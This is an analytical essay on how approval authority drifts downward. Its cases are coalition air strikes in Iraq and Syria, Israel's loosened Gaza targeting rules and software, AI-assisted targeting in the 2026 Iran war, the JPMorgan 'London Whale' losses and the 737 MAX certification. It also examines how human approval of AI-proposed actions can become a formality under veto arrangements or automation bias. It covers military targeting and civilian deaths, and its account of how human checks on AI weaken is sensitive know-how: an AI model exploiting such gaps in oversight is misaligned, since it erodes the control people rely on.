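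Lack of time doesn't explain all of the cell's strikes. Before dawn one day in March 2017, its drones were circling the Syrian village of Karama, where Philipps's sources saw no movement and detected no enemy radios. Talon Anvil had told the crews that it wanted to use all the drones' weapons that day. The team was inclined to watch for a couple of hours, but the cell ordered a 500-pound bomb dropped on a building it believed to be a command centre. The team then counted more than two dozen civilians dead or seriously injured. Central Command told the Times that the strike had never happened. Philipps doesn't say whether the cell called it self-defence, but waiting seems to have carried little danger, so a faster approval procedure would not have helped.

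### Would a more senior approver have stopped the worst strikes?

The bomb that killed more than 100 people in Mosul was the sixth of the 81 engagements on 17 March, and it fell less than an hour and a half into an Iraqi assault. The strike cell in Erbil handled the strike, so no adviser at the front had bypassed the staff. Isler (2017), in *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident*, found that the approver had expected the bomb to affect only the second floor and could not have predicted that civilians were inside.

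A general in Tampa would probably have seen the same report of two snipers on an upper floor and approved the strike too. More time might have helped. Townsend told TIME that the decision took minutes and that bad weather had prevented prolonged surveillance. When the coalition began looking for hostages after the strike, it started "noticing things that probably may have been observable to us before", such as fighters herding people into buildings. Isler also reports that coalition surveillance had seen Islamic State driving families out of their homes in the district, and with another hour someone might have asked where those families had gone.

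In another case, someone else had the missing information on their screen. Philipps reports that a strike near the Syrian town of Baghuz in March 2019 may have killed as many as 70 women and children. Several hours after the strike, the operator of a coalition drone with high-definition video reported possible civilians to American special forces, according to Just Security's *CENTCOM's Full Statement on Baghuz Strike, Annotated*. A slower approval might have given that operator a chance to object, whatever the approver's rank.

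As these cases show, any rule that sets the approver's rank by expected harm sends a strike to a higher officer only when planners know that civilians are in danger, so it does nothing for civilians whom nobody has noticed. The New York Times (2021) obtained the military's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties and found an air war marked by "deeply flawed intelligence" and rushed targeting. If most of the deaths came from strikes that were expected to kill no civilians, changing which general approved the riskier strikes would have had little effect on the number killed.

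### What the reviews found

Civilian deaths rose sharply as the fighting moved into cities. TIME reported that Airwars, a London-based monitoring group, estimated that coalition strikes killed up to 1,062 civilians in August 2017. Much of the fighting that summer was in Raqqa, Islamic State's Syrian capital. Amnesty International and Airwars verified 641 civilian deaths there and estimated the total at 1,600, according to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022).

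The Pentagon asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to study what had gone wrong. RAND's researchers interviewed more than 80 people and read strike logs and casualty assessments, according to *Civilian Casualties*, RAND's own article as reposted by Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently. Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022) reports that the researchers mainly blamed conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence, and found that the military had followed its own procedures.

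RAND also criticised two strategic choices. Encircling Raqqa made it harder for civilians to escape, according to Al-Monitor's *Pentagon could have done more to prevent casualties in key Syria battle* (2022), which attributes the decision to top American officials. The coalition also relied on air power so that it could keep fewer troops on the ground, which reduced the danger to its soldiers but increased it for civilians, as the Washington Examiner's *US and allies didn’t do enough to lessen civilian casualties* explains. Neither choice resulted from approval authority drifting downward. Once civilians were trapped in Raqqa, even a very senior officer approving each strike would have had limited ability to protect them.

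The Joint Chiefs of Staff had ordered an earlier study of civilian casualties from 2015 to 2017. Bryant quotes its finding that delegation "did not directly cause any increase in civilian casualties". But Just Security, two of whose contributors had advised the study group, points to a footnote in which the group says it did not try to explain why casualties rose. It is hard to see how the group could then rule out delegation as a cause, unless the word "directly" makes the finding very narrow. The public version of the study also omits the entire section on cities.

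Two members of the study group disagreed with another finding, that mistaking civilians for fighters had not added much to the toll. They objected that the group had relied on interviews, and people who misidentify a civilian don't know they have done so. The same objection applies to delegation, because a commander who approves a bad strike in good faith may never hear about the dead and will sincerely report that the new arrangements work well.

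### Separating the causes

The delegation of approval authority, fighting in cities and an increase in strikes all came at about the same time. Coalition aircraft dropped just under 5,700 bombs in November and December 2016 and over 7,000 in the next two months, a rise of about a quarter, according to figures in The Washington Times. The December directive took effect during the same period.

A small change in the number of strikes can accompany a large change in deaths if the fighting also moves into a city. In this example, with invented numbers, approvers are equally careful in both periods:

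| | Strikes in open country (0.05 deaths each) | Strikes in dense districts (0.5 deaths each) | Total deaths | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 800 | 200 | 140 | 0.14 |
| After | 500 | 750 | 400 | 0.32 |

In the example, strikes rise by 25% but deaths almost triple. Larry Lewis, an expert on civilian casualties whom the Pentagon hired for a 2018 review, found that the casualty rate in Syria rose every year that Talon Anvil operated there and reached about ten times the rate of similar operations in Afghanistan, according to Fresh Air. The number of strikes therefore can't be the whole explanation. But city fighting and careless approval would both raise the rate, and his finding doesn't distinguish between them. If the real toll in the example were 600, there would be reason to suspect the approval process, because the move into the city accounts for only 400 deaths.

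Delegation can also do harm by increasing the number of strikes. Pilots dropped a record number of bombs in November 2015, soon after the first delegation, and some of those strikes may have been possible only because nobody had to wait for approval from Tampa. An analyst who compared deaths per strike would miss the people killed by these additional strikes. But faster approval may also save lives by shortening a battle. Townsend argued that civilians suffer most when the front stops moving and both sides fire explosives across the same street for days. Lambeth believes that a more forceful campaign from the start would have ended the war sooner and killed fewer civilians. Neither estimates the number of lives saved.

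The fighting in eastern Mosul began before the December directive and continued for several weeks afterwards, so an investigator could compare similar strikes in similar streets under the old and new rules. But the directive also moved advisers closer to the front, where they could see more, and this could hide any harm from looser approval.

A casualty limit allows a cleaner test of whether senior review helps. If strikes with an estimate above ten go to a higher rank, those estimated at nine and at eleven should be nearly alike except for the approver. More unexpected deaths per strike just below the limit than just above it would suggest that the senior officer's review reduced them. The test fails if analysts lower their estimates to stay within the limit, but this would show up as many estimates of nine or ten and suspiciously few of eleven. Self-defence strikes need a separate comparison,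 because many never went through the usual procedure.

All of this requires a record of each strike, with its location, label, casualty estimate, approver's rank and time from request to decision, and a record of the requests that the approver refused. It also requires a count of the dead that doesn't depend on the unit that dropped the bomb. The DoW Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon had started to build a shared data system for civilian harm, but that Pentagon components had since ended the funding and lost or reassigned many of the staff.

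## What happens to approval when software supplies the targets?

An approver can consider only the strikes that somebody proposes, and a shortage of analysts used to limit how many were proposed. In *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (Schogol, 2026), Joseph Votel, the former head of US Central Command, says his command often left information unused because it had too few people to process it. Software now does much of that work. Israel used such software in Gaza from October 2023, and the United States used it against Iran in 2026.

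### The Israeli order of 7 October

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led gunmen attacked southern Israel, killing up to 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. According to *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), Israel's military leadership issued a new order at 1 p.m. that day, letting mid-ranking officers approve air strikes on Gaza that each risked killing up to 20 civilians. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be harmed. They could sometimes risk up to five civilian deaths, but only rarely ten or more.

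The order also widened officers' choice of targets to include the lowest-ranking fighters, who could be attacked at home with their families, and people suspected of handling Hamas's money. Officers needed a senior commander's approval if the target was too close to a sensitive site such as a school, but commanders regularly gave it. Senior generals, and sometimes political leaders, still decided on the few strikes that would endanger more than 100 civilians. Three officers said that one strike approved at this level was the attack on the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari, which the monitoring group Airwars estimates killed at least 125 other people.

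A second order, on the evening of 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Military officials called this a precaution to cap the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the reporters that mid-ranking officers might read the limit as a quota. The military removed it two days later.

Twenty-five strikes at the maximum of 20 civilians each would have used up the daily total of 500, and someone would then have had to choose which further strikes could wait. Without the daily total, any number of officers could each stay within their own limit, and nobody had to add up the results.

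Israel's military made this rule change in one afternoon because its leaders believed that the country faced an existential threat. The change fits badly with the ratchet argument, under which rules loosen in small steps during quiet years and tighten after a disaster. From November 2023 the military tightened some rules again and halved the number of civilians that officers could endanger when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat. The rules stayed much looser than before the war. The military acknowledged the changes but told the newspaper that its methods had consistently followed the law. It also cited the scale of the attack, Hamas's tunnels and the group's practice of hiding among civilians.

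### What the software changed

Israeli officers had prepared for a war in Gaza with a "target bank", a database of hundreds of militants and places they had already researched. The air force used up much of it within days. Intelligence officers then came under intense pressure to find more targets, and five told Kingsley and his colleagues that many officers were encouraged to propose a certain number each day.

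They turned to software such as Lavender, a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses, and the Gospel, a system that could automatically compare phone conversations, satellite images and phone signals. In one common method, software checked whether a phone was near its owner's home address. If it was, the system recorded the owner's calls, and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to decide whether they had found a wanted man.

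Units differed in how much they checked. Some officers would confirm a man as a militant only if they heard him talk about his part in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough, although six officers said the databases sometimes contained outdated information. The military denies that relying on Lavender alone was its policy and says superiors would have overruled an analyst who did so. Both accounts could be true, since a busy unit can drop a check that headquarters still requires, as Snook's idea of practical drift would predict.

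A statistical model often supplied the estimate of civilian harm as well. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels to estimate how many residents remained. Officers usually assumed that the people in a particular building had left at the same rate as their neighbours.

Suppose 60 people lived in a building before the war, and phone use in the sector has fallen to 30% of its old level. The model estimates that 18 people remain, which is within the limit of 20. But if half of the remaining residents have no electricity to charge their phones, the true number is 36. The officer still sees 18 and may approve the strike. The model also did not account for families crowding together for safety.

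From November, American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model. The estimates could also be hours old by the time of the strike. In one case, nobody had checked the target's location for seven hours. He had already left, and the bomb killed two women. The Israeli military rarely tried to count the dead civilians, even in its reviews after strikes, so officers had almost no way to find out how wrong the model was.

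The order set which proposals a mid-ranking officer could approve, and the software increased the number of proposals, so the two effects multiply. As an invented example, suppose analysts find 20 targets a day by hand or 100 with software, and an officer may approve 20% of them under the old limit or 80% under the new one. The table shows how many strikes the officer could approve each day.

| | Old limit | New limit |
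|---|---|---|
| Targets found by hand | 4 | 16 |
| Targets found with software | 20 | 80 |

In this example, the order alone quadruples the number of strikes, and the software alone multiplies it by five. Together they multiply it by 20. Their real shares are hard to work out because both changes came within days of each other. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* repeats the group's count of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people in October 2023. That was almost five times its count for any comparable period elsewhere, but it reflects the combined effect of the order, the software and the ferocity of the war.

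The killing of Shaldan al-Najjar shows how the order could make a strike deadlier with little help from software. Israel had known for years that he was a senior commander of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Before bombing his home in 2014, it telephoned neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone escaped. The order of 7 October made such roof warnings optional. Three days later, a one-ton bomb hit his siblings' home without any warning, killing him and 20 members of his extended family.

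### How fast did strikes go in Iran?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American staff planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources. Maven shows the result on a digital map, and every American combatant command, or regional headquarters, uses the system, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that senior officials said Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. Staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

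Maven also contains language models, and accounts of their role differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. An analyst still has to work out whether a point of interest is a target, but may only have to agree to a finished target.

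The best-known figure for the pace comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. According to Common Dreams, he wrote in a sworn declaration to a federal court in Mississippi that a version of Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's xAI, had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That averages one target every 2.9 minutes, but the pace was faster at first. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), or one every 86 seconds. A Pentagon fact sheet quoted in IANS's *Over 1,700 targets struck in Iran, claims US* (2026) implies that they hit about one every four minutes over the next two days.

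These averages don't measure how long an approver spent on each target, because approvals can come long before a strike and several people can work at once. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the campaign followed months and in some cases years of planning against these targets, as IANS (2026) reported. The same rate of strikes is compatible with very different approval times. If one officer had approved all 2,000 targets in the 90 days before the war, working eight hours a day, each decision could have taken almost 22 minutes. If 30 officers had split the targets and worked throughout the 96 hours, each decision could have taken 86 minutes. A commander who signed a list of 500 targets in an hour would have spent seven seconds on each.

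Targets that appeared during the fighting are more informative, because nobody could have approved them before the war. They made up more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets struck by early April, according to Caine's figures in Free Press Journal's *US Hits Over 13,000 Targets, 13 American Troops Killed In Iran War*. That is about 105 a day over 38 days, across all of Iran. A similar load has occurred before, when coalition forces carried out 81 engagements in a single day for one Iraqi force in Mosul in 2017. To find out whether the pace in Iran shortened reviews, an investigator would need the time of each request and decision, and the number of approvers on duty.

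### What does it mean that a human decides?

American leaders say people still make the final decision. President Trump told Time magazine that he would not let AI make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America. David Deptula, a retired general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Schogol that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets and AI that controls it.

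There seems to be no public evidence that a machine approved a strike in Iran. But the power to approve strikes is formal authority, and a commander can keep it while losing real authority. When software has combined thousands of reports, the commander is in much the same position as the poorly informed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. The commander also sees only the targets on the list, and can reject one but can't easily tell whether a more important one is missing.

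Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The British defence institute RUSI warns in *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* that technology may end up driving human decisions because people and machines work at different speeds. Human Rights Watch warns in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that the standard of civilian protection "drifts downwards" when armed forces accept limited human judgement and rely on probabilities instead. Existing law leaves room for this because, according to CNN, it makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but doesn't explicitly limit where in the process they may use AI.

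These are warnings about what could happen. A test could check them by deliberately including a school mislabelled as a military building among the software's proposals and seeing whether the people approving targets catch the error. Something close to this happened by accident on the first day of the war.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised by Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. It had been inside the base until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis reported by Air Force Times.

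American records still listed the building as part of the base. The preliminary inquiry traced the error to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Just Security. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), which cites American media. The Decoder reports that nobody ever saw the note.

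Sources disagree about how much AI was to blame. Semafor's sources blame people. Reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared new satellite photos with old ones. American officials quoted by CCTV said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. According to Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike, but the findings he summarises also include flawed intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts.

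Three people gave CNN another explanation, repeated in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts about old intelligence, and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck it. If those alerts appeared in the software that staff used to plan the strike, a missing warning can't explain the error. If they appeared in a different program, both accounts could be right, because staff looking only at Maven might have taken the lack of a warning to mean that someone had checked the record.

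Neither account describes software approving the strike. It is also unclear whether Maven proposed the school as a target, which more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March. The reports do support the narrower conclusion that people approved a strike based on a record that nobody had updated. As with the Mosul bomb, a more senior approver would probably have had the same information, and a rule based on expected harm would have given no reason to send the decision higher.

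Suppose an analyst needs four hours to recheck one target's record against recent images. Rechecking the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 4,000 hours, or one working week for 100 analysts, which would have been feasible during months of planning. Once the war was under way, rechecking 105 new targets a day would have taken more than 50 analysts working full time, and each check would have delayed a strike by four hours.

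The Pentagon has not released its findings. By July the investigation had been with a military command for months, and leaders had not ordered the standard review of the intelligence, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). Members of Congress were demanding the results that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The administration had not directly accepted blame after more than 120 days, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, an official told Associated Press (2026). Most of what is known about Maven's part therefore comes from anonymous officials. The full record should show who approved the target and when, and whether that person saw any warning.

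### A doctrine that lets software go first

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, *Joint Targeting*, but did not publish it. Bloomberg reported on the doctrine after seeing internal documents, and *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises that report. Under the existing procedures, a human operator starts each action. Under the new doctrine, AI could start some steps itself while a person supervises. A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Bloomberg that the revision had been in preparation for several years and drew on lessons from past operations.

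How much this change matters depends on which steps the software may start. A mistake wastes only a little time if the software orders a new satellite image when a missile launcher moves, but if it mistakenly assigns an aircraft and a bomb to the launcher, the supervisor has to interrupt a strike that is already being prepared.

A defense official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own. This is compatible with the doctrine, since the official was describing present tools and the doctrine also covers future ones. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US special operations forces, said he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, according to SecurityWeek. He added that people would first need confidence that the AI would deliver violence only where they intended.

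### Approval and veto

Lawyers and officials say a human supervisor is "in the loop" if the system needs their approval before it acts, and "on the loop" if they can only watch the system and stop it. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, notes that the White House bars agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

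The two powers differ most when the person does nothing. Under prior approval the action waits, and under a veto it goes ahead. Suppose that software makes *n* proposals an hour, of which a share *b* are bad. A person can review *m* of them and catches a share *c* of the bad ones reviewed. If *n* is at least as large as *m*, the number of bad actions carried out each hour is:

with prior approval: *mb*(1 − *c*)

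with a veto: *b*(*n* − *mc*)

For example, suppose 5% of proposals are bad, and the reviewer reads 20 an hour, catches 80% of the bad ones and rejects no sound ones.

| Proposals an hour | Bad actions with prior approval | Bad actions with a veto | Sound actions left waiting under prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 76 |

The two arrangements are equally safe as long as the reviewer can keep up. At 100 proposals an hour, a veto lets through 21 times as many bad actions as prior approval, but prior approval delays 76 sound ones, and in a war some of those might have protected troops under fire. The table also makes prior approval look better than it is by assuming that the reviewer reads as carefully with a long queue as with none.

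A veto can fail even when the reviewer has time to spare. At three requests an hour, the director of the chemical plant misses a 30-minute deadline 22% of the time. If switch-offs went ahead unless she objected within half an hour, 22% of them would take effect before she had decided. She could lower that share by skipping requests that had passed the deadline, but then nobody would review those.

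A veto makes most sense when waiting is more dangerous than a mistake, as when a missile is about to hit a ship, or when the action is easy to undo. A planned strike on a building is hard to undo, and delaying it is less dangerous than making a mistake.

Prior approval can become a formality. The research institute SIPRI (2025) distinguishes autonomous weapons, which have a direct path from identifying a target to attacking it, from decision-support software, which people use in more phases of targeting. It adds that the distinction can blur, depending on how armed forces use the systems. An officer might accept every proposal unread, perhaps through automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. The officer would still formally approve each strike, but the result would be the same as if the officer had only a veto and never used it.

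Moving from approval to veto may not require new technology. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Much therefore depends on the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and on bills in Congress. The change would also be easy to miss, because the same officer would sit at the same screen and there would no longer be a queue of actions awaiting approval to reveal an overload. To detect the change, an inspector would have to count the actions that went ahead before anyone had opened them.

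## How do approval limits loosen in companies and regulators?

Approval limits also loosen in companies and civilian regulators, which seldom face the deadlines of battle. The US government publishes some of its own limits, including those for contracts awarded without full competition. An official who wants to skip open bidding must justify it in writing, and larger contracts need approval from someone more senior. All these limits rose in October 2025, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025).

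| Who approves | Old upper limit | New upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting officer | $750,000 | $900,000 |
| Competition advocate | $15 million | $20 million |
| Head of the purchasing organisation | $75 million ($100 million in defence, NASA and the Coast Guard) | $90 million ($150 million) |
| The agency's senior procurement executive | None | None |

A $17 million contract that once needed approval from the head of the purchasing organisation now needs approval only from the competition advocate. A lower estimate of the contract's value would also have moved the approval down to the advocate.

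An approval limit that nobody changes becomes stricter as prices rise. With inflation at 3% a year, a $5,000 limit covers half as much after about 24 years, and ordinary purchases that once fell below it need approval from busier, more senior people. Raising the limit in line with prices keeps approval authority where it was, so a higher limit counts as drift only if it has risen faster than inflation.

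### Three times the limit after inflation

A US federal employee can usually make a purchase below the micro-purchase threshold without seeking competing quotes, as long as the price is reasonable. The threshold rose from $3,000 to $3,500 on 1 October 2015, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *FAR Thresholds Adjusted for Inflation* (2015). It later reached $10,000, then rose to $15,000 on 1 October 2025.

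To put an old limit into today's money, multiply it by the change in the consumer price index. The index stood at 237.8 in October 2015 and at 320.8 in April 2025, the month the government used for its latest adjustment:

$3,500 × 320.8 ÷ 237.8 = about $4,720

| Period | Limit | Limit in April 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Just before October 2015 | $3,000 | $4,050 |
| From October 2015 | $3,500 | $4,720 |
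| Just before October 2025 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| From October 2025 | $15,000 | $15,000 |

The limit has risen by $11,500 since October 2015. Inflation accounts for about $1,220 of that, so almost 90% of the rise is real loosening. After inflation, an employee can now spend roughly three times as much before having to seek quotes.

Over half of the rise came with the jump to $10,000, which was far too large to be an inflation adjustment and took an act of Congress. The 2025 increase came under a 2004 law that makes agencies adjust such limits for inflation every five years, and the agencies said the purpose was to "maintain the status quo". But this limit rose by 50%, while prices had risen by only 35% since October 2015, when the limit was still $3,500.

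This is because the law requires limits of this size to be rounded to the nearest $5,000, so an adjusted figure of $13,000 becomes $15,000. Rounding can also keep a limit from rising. The agencies had proposed raising a $15 million ceiling on simplified purchasing, but left it unchanged when the final calculation fell just short of the amount needed to round up.

Near a rounding boundary, a small change in the price index can raise a limit by a full rounding step. The agencies had always used the index for March, but in 2025 they switched to April's because they thought it reflected inflation more accurately. April's index was 0.3% higher. If a limit is rounded to the nearest $50,000, an adjusted figure of $324,900 becomes $300,000, but a figure 0.3% higher becomes $350,000.

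Raising the limit by half, from $10,000 to $15,000, put only about 9% more awards below it. According to the Federal Register notice, an average of about 562,000 awards a year were at or below $10,000 in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, and about 49,000 more were between $10,000 and $15,000. An auditor who looked only at the dollar limit would therefore overstate how much review had disappeared.

The threshold rose through rule changes meant to reduce paperwork. Without increases, inflation would have subjected more purchases to purchasing rules each year, and the agencies wanted to spare suppliers that burden. Many commenters on the 2025 proposal wanted a larger increase and supported a bill that would raise the threshold to $25,000. Congress chose the formula and the jump to $10,000, but it isn't clear that anyone considered whether the threshold should triple in real terms.

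Some limits in the same regulation have tightened. The micro-purchase threshold is $2,000 for construction work covered by federal wage rules and $2,500 for services covered by similar rules. The inflation law excludes both, so they become stricter every year without anyone deciding to tighten them. In April 2025, $2,500 bought what about $1,850 had bought in October 2015. Several commenters asked the agencies to raise the wage-rule limits, but the agencies replied that they had no authority to do so.

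The ratchet argument assumes that everyone notices the burden of an approval but hardly anyone notices its benefit. Wage rules may be an exception because workers and their unions know what they would lose if the rules were loosened.

### How a new model ended a breach at JPMorgan

In 2012 the bank JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. Other traders called the man behind the positions the "London Whale" because his trades were so large. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its report on the losses in March 2013.

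Senior managers can't approve every trade, so a bank gives its traders a blanket approval up to certain risk limits. If the traders go over a limit, somebody more senior has to make them cut their positions or agree to a higher limit. One common measure is value at risk, or VaR. JPMorgan's version estimated the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one day in twenty. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve centred on zero, then:

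VaR = 1.645 × standard deviation of the daily gain or loss

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit has a VaR limit of $100 million. Its model estimates a standard deviation of $80 million, which gives a VaR of $132 million and breaches the limit. A new model then estimates a standard deviation of $40 million. The VaR falls to $66 million, and the traders can take more risk although they haven't sold anything.

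In January 2012, trades by one JPMorgan unit pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk (VaR) limit of $125 million. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, approved a temporary increase to $140 million. At the end of the month the bank moved the unit to a new model, which cut the unit's reported VaR by about half. The breach ended, and the traders kept adding to their positions. In May the bank abandoned the model and restated the unit's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

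The two most senior people involved had considered an increase of 12%. Halving the estimate gave the unit as much extra room as doubling its own limit would have, but the change was approved as a technical matter. The unit that made the trades had developed the model itself. A separate group at the bank reviewed and approved the model, although it relied on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand.

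This was reclassification by measurement, since a change in how risk was measured brought the same trades within the limit. A lower casualty estimate can likewise bring an air strike within a commander's limit. The pressure came from traders, who wanted to keep their positions, and from the bank, which wanted to report less risk because riskier positions require more capital. The subcommittee also found that managers largely ignored the portfolio's breaches of other risk limits or ended them by raising the limit.

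A lower estimate can be an honest correction, and people in the unit believed the old model overstated the risk. The bank could have tested this by counting the days when losses exceeded the VaR. With a correct VaR, that should happen on about 3 of 60 trading days. If the true standard deviation in the example were still $80 million, losses would exceed the new VaR of $66 million on about 12 of those 60 days. But the test takes about three months, and the traders could use the extra room under the limit immediately.

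### How Boeing's employees came to approve Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, approves an airliner in two stages. It first certifies the design. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. The FAA has long let manufacturers do some of this work.

According to an FAA timeline (2023), the agency gave certain types of organisation broad approval work between the 1950s and the 1990s. Since the 2000s, a single programme, Organization Designation Authorization, has been open to almost every manufacturer that can show a sound internal compliance organisation. Congress mandated the programme, according to Good Morning America. Boeing's unit under the programme is made up of Boeing employees who act for the FAA.

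The FAA had practical reasons to delegate. A manufacturer's engineers know a new aircraft better than anyone at the regulator, and the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had only 47 employees, World of Aviation reported. The Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, found that the FAA office's engineers struggled to balance their own certification work with overseeing Boeing's.

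The 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967. It included new flight control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Investigators found that MCAS contributed to both crashes.

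The delegated share of the MAX's certification grew during the programme and reached 87% by 2016, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The delegated work included the plans for the flight controls and stabilizer, which covered MCAS. Even a small retained share could be enough if the regulator keeps the right parts. Suppose only one of a design's 100 parts could bring the aircraft down. A regulator who keeps 13 parts at random has a 13% chance of checking the dangerous one, but a regulator who knows which part it is needs to keep only that one.

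The FAA depended partly on Boeing to find out which parts those were, much as Garicano's hierarchy depends on its junior members. Boeing officials mentioned the MCAS software at meetings with the FAA in 2012 and 2013, but they concentrated on the larger engines and other changes, according to the inspector general's timeline in Insurance Journal (2020). The Department of Transportation OIG found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

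It also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, so Snook's practical drift fits the case poorly. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, called the aircraft "compliant and not safe". In the committee's report, its Democratic staff blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" and regulatory capture, meaning the agency had come to serve the company it regulated.

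Boeing's approvers were also in a harder position than a junior manager who signs for a busy director, because their employer stood to gain when they approved. The inspector general concluded that the programme's structure did not make them independent enough.

Other reviewers defended delegation. FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* reports that a panel of outside safety experts credited the system with helping to make aviation safe and warned against dismantling it. FAA figures cited by the Senate Commerce Committee show that the rate of commercial aviation deaths fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018. The delegation programme expanded over the same period, so delegation is at least compatible with a very good safety record. But better engines, training and air traffic control also affect the death rate, and the rate can't show whether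 the FAA kept the right parts of the MAX for its own review.

Approval work on the Boeing 737 MAX moved from the FAA to Boeing mainly through a rule change that let the company's employees make findings the agency would otherwise have made. The main pressure to delegate was a shortage of FAA staff and expertise. Congress decided that the FAA should delegate, but it did not set how much of the MAX's certification work the agency should hand over. That share seems to have grown as the FAA delegated one area after another, while keeping the formal authority to certify the aircraft.

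### What the FAA took back, and what it returned

After the crashes, the FAA took back authority from Boeing in several steps. In November 2019 it told Boeing that only the FAA would issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. AVweb's *FAA Takes Over All New MAX Airworthiness Certifications* quotes the agency's conditions for returning that power, which included "fully functional quality control and verification processes". In 2022 the FAA also took over issuing certificates for Boeing's 787 because of production quality problems.

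These steps did not address the design approval that had failed before the crashes. An inspector who issues an airworthiness certificate checks that the aircraft matches the approved design and is in a safe condition. MCAS was part of that design, so a correctly built MAX would have passed whether the inspector worked for Boeing or for the FAA.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became US law on 27 December 2020, gives the FAA a say over which of a manufacturer's employees may act for it in approving designs. For large passenger aircraft, it also stops the agency from delegating certain safety findings until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. In September 2022 the FAA ordered manufacturers to investigate and report any interference with these employees, and gave the employees a way to speak to its officials directly.

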